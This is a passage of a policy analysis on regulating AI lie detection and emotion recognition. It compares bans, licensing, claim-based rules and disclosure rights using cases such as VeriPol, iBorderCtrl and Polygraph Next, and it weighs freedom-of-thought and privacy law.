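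Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. Public authorities that use these systems, and their suppliers, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Private employers have no such final deadline. If a company starts selling a text-only interview score in November 2027, it can keep supplying it to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. Under the amendment's recitals, one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline covers later units of the same type and model. This spares companies from recertifying old products but also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline.

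The rule may also discourage improvements. VeriPol's data was several years out of date when police stopped using the tool. If they brought it back unchanged, they could argue that it had entered service in 2018 and did not have to comply until August 2030. If they retrained it after December 2027 on recent reports, with better evidence of who had lied, that might count as a significant change, which would require it to comply immediately.

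## Which rules would suit AI that infers mental states?

Critics object that automated lie detection is unreliable, and that it would be wrong even if it were reliable because it intrudes on people's minds. Better evidence could answer the first objection, so it supports a ban that lasts until independent testing has shown that a tool works. No system tried at borders, by police or in hiring has publicly met that standard. The objection about intrusion could support a permanent ban, but it applies to some systems much more than to others.

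### Five kinds of rule

#### A full ban

Some human rights groups want to prohibit emotion recognition altogether. ARTICLE 19's *EU* (2021), a statement on the court ruling about iBorderCtrl's files, supports a ban on the grounds that the technology is pseudoscientific and inconsistent with human rights standards. The group, which campaigns for free expression, also considers research into the technology's use a huge waste of money. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch data protection authority to ban emotion recognition wherever human rights are at stake.

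The EU's data protection bodies took a slightly softer position while the AI Act was still a proposal. They wanted a ban with exceptions for well-defined health and research purposes, according to Kolman's (2025) law thesis, *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*.

A full ban is relatively easy to enforce, because nobody has to argue about accuracy or consent. But proposals to ban emotion recognition usually cover only faces, voices and bodies, so they would not apply to software that judges honesty from text. Banning research as well would make it harder to find out whether the technology is still as unreliable as its critics believe.

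#### A ban where people cannot easily refuse

Kolman proposes banning emotion recognition in relationships of unequal power, including policing, asylum, border control and public services, except for medical purposes with free and informed consent. *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), the digital rights group Access Now's response to the European Commission, also calls for a ban on emotion recognition by police and migration authorities. The group finds it "incomprehensible" that the AI Act's ban covers workplaces and schools but not these settings.

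The complaint about inconsistency is fair, because a job applicant who dislikes a video interview can sometimes apply elsewhere, while a traveller has to deal with the border authorities.

Access Now also argues that the Act already bans iBorderCtrl, because a border post is the guard's workplace. This argument is ingenious but unlikely to succeed, because the software assessed travellers, not the guard. It would also leave the Act's separate rules for lie detectors at borders with almost nothing to regulate, since officials use every such tool at work.

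American proposals have concentrated on employment. In California, a bill known as AB 1883 would stop companies from using AI to work out what their staff are feeling (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*). The proposed restrictions also cover collecting neural data (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*).

Police forces have resisted strict limits on their use of AI. Jones and Lanneau (2025) report in *Automating Authority* that European police chiefs publicly asked for exemptions from the AI Act in 2022, while an informal group of senior officers lobbied governments in private. An internal document credits the group with "important changes" to the governments' position. The changes it lists concern matters such as definitions and fingerprinting, so they do not show that police lobbied for lie detectors in particular.

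#### Proof before use

A lawmaker who accepts only the reliability objection could allow a tool once an independent evaluator had tested it in the setting where officials would use it. Some regulators' warnings are consistent with this approach. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, said in 2022 that emotional analysis did not seem to be "backed by science" (Biometric Update, *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis*). He thought it harmless as entertainment but unsuitable for critical decisions. In 2025, the Dutch regulator called AI emotion recognition "dubious and risky" and wanted strict regulation (MLex, *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*).

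Such a rule needs a pass mark, and overall accuracy would be a poor one. Suppose the law required at least half of all flags to be right. A tool would pass only if:

base rate ≥ false positive rate ÷ (sensitivity + false positive rate)

If a rule required at least half of a tool's flags to be correct, iBorderCtrl, at its laboratory accuracy of about 75%, would meet it only if at least 25% of travellers were lying. VeriPol, at its published error rates, would meet it only if at least about 9.5% of robbery reports were false, roughly twice the share that Spanish police have recorded in most years. A lawmaker could reasonably set a lower standard for a tool that only prompts a quick document check, and a higher one for a tool that can end someone's career.

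The evaluator's independence matters as much as the pass mark. DCSA, the US defence agency behind Polygraph Next, says its credibility assessment centre oversees 30 federal polygraph programmes and helps to test and validate new tools. The centre has relevant expertise, but it would be assessing a product that its own agency wants. ExecutiveGov reports that the prototype programme first benchmarks tools for sensing and scoring, then validates them in a laboratory. That order is sensible, but laboratory results would not be enough for a licence.

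Biometric Update suggests that a new directive on using such measurements in US security clearances would have to define acceptable behavioural evidence, ways of measuring accuracy and bias, and privacy safeguards. The same list would be a good outline for a licence in any country.

Requiring Congress to authorise biometric surveillance would force a public debate, but a vote cannot establish that a detector works. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. Agencies would need explicit authorisation from Congress, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

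Evidence that a system works can also go out of date. Access Now wants even minor changes to a model or its training data to trigger a new assessment under the AI Act, and wants systems that keep learning to be reassessed at least every six months. Small changes can alter a model's errors, but a full assessment after every change would discourage updates, and VeriPol shows the risk of not updating a tool. Rerunning a fixed set of independent tests after small changes would be cheaper.

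#### Rules based on what a product claims

Laws like the one in Massachusetts apply to anything that purports to detect lies, which gives vendors a reason to rename their scores. A vendor's claim determines only which products the law covers, so lawmakers still have to decide whether to ban those products, license them or require a notice.

One remedy is to broaden what the rules cover. Kolman suggests reading "intentions" in the AI Act widely enough to include other inner states. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, goes further and includes protections for neural data and for information that could reveal mental states (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026). The Recommendation is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*), and it concerns neurotechnology, not cameras or text analysis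 in general.

If lawmakers applied a rule about information that "could reveal" a mental state to all software, the rule would cover nearly every video call and email. A rule based on how the buyer uses the output, as suggested earlier for employment law, would be more practical.

#### Disclosure and a right to contest

The mildest approach lets organisations use the software if they tell people about it and allow them to challenge the result. Kolman cites interviews in which representatives of both industry and civil society favoured privacy protection and opt-in consent. Access Now wants the Commission to strengthen the right to an explanation by following the February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must receive meaningful information about an automated decision even when trade secrets are involved, which means weighing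 secrecy against their rights.

In practice, people may learn very little about the emotion recognition used on them. Kolman describes a Dutch survey of about 30 customer service organisations, in which those that used emotion recognition gave only general announcements or explained it when asked. Data protection law may require a company to disclose only that it infers emotions, not which emotion it inferred about a particular caller. The right to object to a fully automated decision does not help when a guard or recruiter formally makes the decision.

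Even full disclosure would not help people prove that they believed what they said. Regulators are often better placed to challenge a system than the people it judges. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank about €700,000 for analyzing customers' emotions on service calls. According to Kolman, the authority opened the case itself and found that the bank had no valid legal basis and had not properly informed customers.

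### How the rules would have affected four systems

The table applies each rule in its usual form. Campaigners' bans mostly concern biometric data, and defence agencies often have exemptions.

| Rule | iBorderCtrl | VeriPol | Facial scoring of applicants | Polygraph Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on emotion recognition | Stopped, possibly before the research began | Missed, because it analyzed only text | Stopped | Stopped only without a defence exemption |
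| Ban where people cannot easily refuse | Stopped at the border, though laboratory research could continue | Missed, unless the ban included text | Stopped | Stopped only without a defence exemption |
| Proof before use | Stopped, unless the pilots had shown acceptable error rates | Delayed until someone tested it on new reports | Stopped, unless the vendor could validate the emotion scores | Changed, because an outside body would have to test it |
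| Rules based on claims | Covered | Covered | Possibly missed if sold as a measure of "employability" | Covered |
| Disclosure and a right to contest | Changed, because travellers would see their scores | Changed a little, though police could delay the notice | Changed, because some applicants might decline | Changed a little, because staff could hardly refuse |

VeriPol is a problem for supporters of a ban on reading emotions from faces and voices, because the ban would not have affected it. Police used it on tens of thousands of real reports, far more than the number of people known to have taken part in the border pilots. A requirement for proof that such tools work would have affected VeriPol, because its developers never published a test on reports from a later year.

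Relying on claims creates the opposite problem for facial scoring of applicants. Vendors can sell it without mentioning honesty more easily than the other three, though it is also the easiest of the four to ban as emotion recognition. A law triggered by either emotion recognition or claims about honesty would cover more than a law with only one of those triggers.

Whether Polygraph Next would be restricted depends more on exemptions than on the choice of rule. For example, the 1988 US Act exempts governments, and the AI Act exempts purely military systems. The new bill in Congress might restrict contactless sensors, but it is unclear whether testing an agency's own staff would count as biometric surveillance.

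### Would a reliable lie detector still be wrong?

A perfect detector would make no false accusations, so the usual statistical criticisms would not apply. But Kolman argues that better science would make concerns about intrusion more serious, because an accurate system reveals more than an inaccurate one.

Alexandra Prégent, a researcher at Leiden University, explored "fully functional" emotion recognition in a thesis. In one of her scenarios, described in the Ukrainian news report *Искусственный интеллект и распознавание эмоций*, a system correctly detects that a surgeon is distressed before a difficult operation. The cause is a painful divorce and worry about a child. The hospital takes the surgeon off the operation, and the surgeon has to reveal private matters to explain the reading.

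The example combines two harms. The first concerns reliability, because the hospital may be wrong to infer that the surgeon cannot operate, even though the system reads the emotion correctly. The second is the loss of privacy when the surgeon is forced to explain, which would occur even if the surgeon really were unfit to work.

#### What the legal sources protect

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought. In General Comment 22 (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted this right as allowing no limitations, and added that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly lets states restrict how people manifest their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves.

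The right to private life, in Article 8 of the Convention, is weaker than freedom of thought because a state may interfere with it when this is necessary and proportionate. A government can therefore argue that catching smugglers or spies justifies lie detection if it interferes only with privacy, but no security benefit can justify lie detection that violates freedom of thought.

The right to silence offers a narrower argument. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that this right respects an accused person's will to remain silent, but does not cover material that exists independently of that will, such as blood or breath samples. The US Supreme Court allowed a compulsory blood test in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), but remarked in a side comment that forcing someone to take a lie detector test would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth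 Amendment".

A lie detector does not fit neatly on either side of this line. Like blood, a racing pulse is outside a person's control, but the examiner treats it as part of the answer to a question. The argument is strongest for a suspect whom police compel to take a test. It is much weaker for a job applicant, whom nobody has accused of a crime, or for someone who chooses to report a robbery, at least until the police begin to suspect them.

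#### Courts and interviewers have always judged honesty

Jurors decide whether to believe witnesses, border guards decide whether to believe travellers, and criminal courts have to decide what a defendant intended. If it were wrong in itself to draw conclusions about another person's mind, much of the justice system would be unlawful. A lie detector also tests a statement a person has made, rather than searching through their thoughts at random. Anyone who makes a statement invites others to decide whether to believe it.

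This reply defeats the broadest version of the objection, but it is less convincing when a device measures something that a listener could never notice. People have some control over their words and expressions, and they know that others can see and hear them. They cannot easily hide their heart rate or pore activity from a sensor across the room. Kolman regards using signals that other people cannot perceive as more intrusive than ordinary observation.

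On this reasoning, the objection applies most strongly to the contactless sensing planned for Polygraph Next. It applies less to iBorderCtrl, which analyzed visible movements, though in far more detail than a guard could. It hardly applies to VeriPol, which analyzed a report that the complainant had asked the police to take.

A law could restrict the topics of a test as well as the technology, much as many countries bar employers from asking applicants certain personal questions. A customs officer might use a lie detector when asking what is in a suitcase, which officers already have the right to ask. An employer that used the same device to test political loyalty would come much closer to punishing people for their thoughts.

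### Where should the rules stop?

**Text-only inference.** Text analysis should face the same reliability test as face and voice analysis, because a false accusation does the same harm whichever data produced it. Regulators should not exempt text because software is better at analyzing it, or ban its analysis as mind-reading, since the person chose the words. The issue extends beyond police reports. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Defense Department has also shown interest in using language processing to judge credibility.

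Lawmakers could exempt software that points to facts someone can check. If the software flags that a supposedly stolen phone made a call from its owner's home, a detective can investigate the call and the complainant can respond. Neither can do much to check or answer a flag that the theft report is short and contains many negations.

**Fatigue detection.** A camera that warns a driver whose eyelids are closing is easier to justify than a lie detector, because researchers can compare its warnings with steering errors or missed signals, and a false alarm normally just annoys the driver for a moment. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as fatigue. Kolman sees this exclusion as a possible loophole.

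Both views are reasonable, because the same eye measurements could support a later claim about stress or mental effort. A sensible exemption would let the system warn the driver but stop the employer from storing the recordings for disciplinary use. It should not cover Prégent's surgeon, whose employer also claimed to be acting for safety.

**Neutral transcription.** Transcripts help interviewers who type slowly and suspects who later dispute what was said. Transcription involves no judgement of honesty, so it needs no special rule against mental-state inference. But Kolman notes that recording outward behaviour can raise rights problems when organisations use it to profile people. If an agency later runs a transcript through a deception classifier, the strict rules should apply to that step, and the agency should keep the original recording so that someone can check for transcription errors.

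**General-purpose language models.** *The prospect of 'fully functional' ERTs*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, describes a May 2024 demonstration in which an OpenAI researcher asked ChatGPT to assess his emotions from his face. A recruiter can just as easily paste in an applicant's answer and ask whether it is a lie. There may be no contract for a lie detector, no marketing that presents the product as one, and no record that the employer used it that way.

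A rule that binds the official or employer would be more precise than forbidding models to discuss honesty, which would block many harmless requests, such as help with a suspicious email. Under this rule, nobody could use a model's opinion of a person's truthfulness in a decision unless that use had passed the same tests as a dedicated product. The rule would be difficult to enforce against a single recruiter using a phone, but easier against organisations that build prompts for such opinions into routine procedures, especially if they had to keep logs.

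### The case against strict rules

The best argument for allowing imperfect software is that people are also bad at detecting lies, so a ban could lead to worse decisions. The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues gives this argument some support, because people made more correct decisions when they saw the software's verdict.

However, if the software were banned, officials could check documents and records instead of relying on intuition. They could also use interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding. Such interviews are about as accurate in studies as text-analysis software. Critics of lie detectors should hold people to the same standards, and a guard who claims to spot liars from their body language deserves no more trust than iBorderCtrl.

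Researchers also need realistic data. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Lie-Detection Technology*, Battelle, a research contractor that has tested such devices, points out that a suspect's state of mind is hard to recreate in volunteers who know the stakes are not real. The need for realistic data is a good reason to reject a ban on all research, but a weaker reason to allow ordinary use, because officials who act on a score can influence the evidence, as they did in VeriPol's pilot.

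Researchers can run a field test without putting people at risk. The voice stress study in an Oklahoma jail produced error rates even though the researchers had promised the men that nobody could use their answers against them. A research exemption could require researchers to give participants similar protection, hide the scores from anyone making decisions about them, and publish the errors. Under those conditions, iBorderCtrl's pilots might have been worth running.

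Finally, a ban can push companies towards products or countries that it does not cover. EyeDetect is used mainly outside the United States, and lawyers advise avoiding suppliers who advertise "honesty scoring". Both may be signs of this shift. Access Now wants EU rules to also cover exporters, so that companies cannot sell prohibited systems abroad. That would prevent some of the shift, but it would not affect vendors based outside the EU.

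Displacement does not always happen, and when it does, it does not always leave people worse off. Spain's National Police is not known to have replaced VeriPol with another lie detector. Under public criticism, HireVue moved from analysing faces to analysing words, which are at least a better source of evidence. The risk of displacement is greatest when a law names one technology, as the exemptions in the 1988 US Act do with the polygraph. It is smaller when the law restricts the decision, because an employer who cannot legally reject someone because of an unproven honesty score gains little by buying that score under another name.
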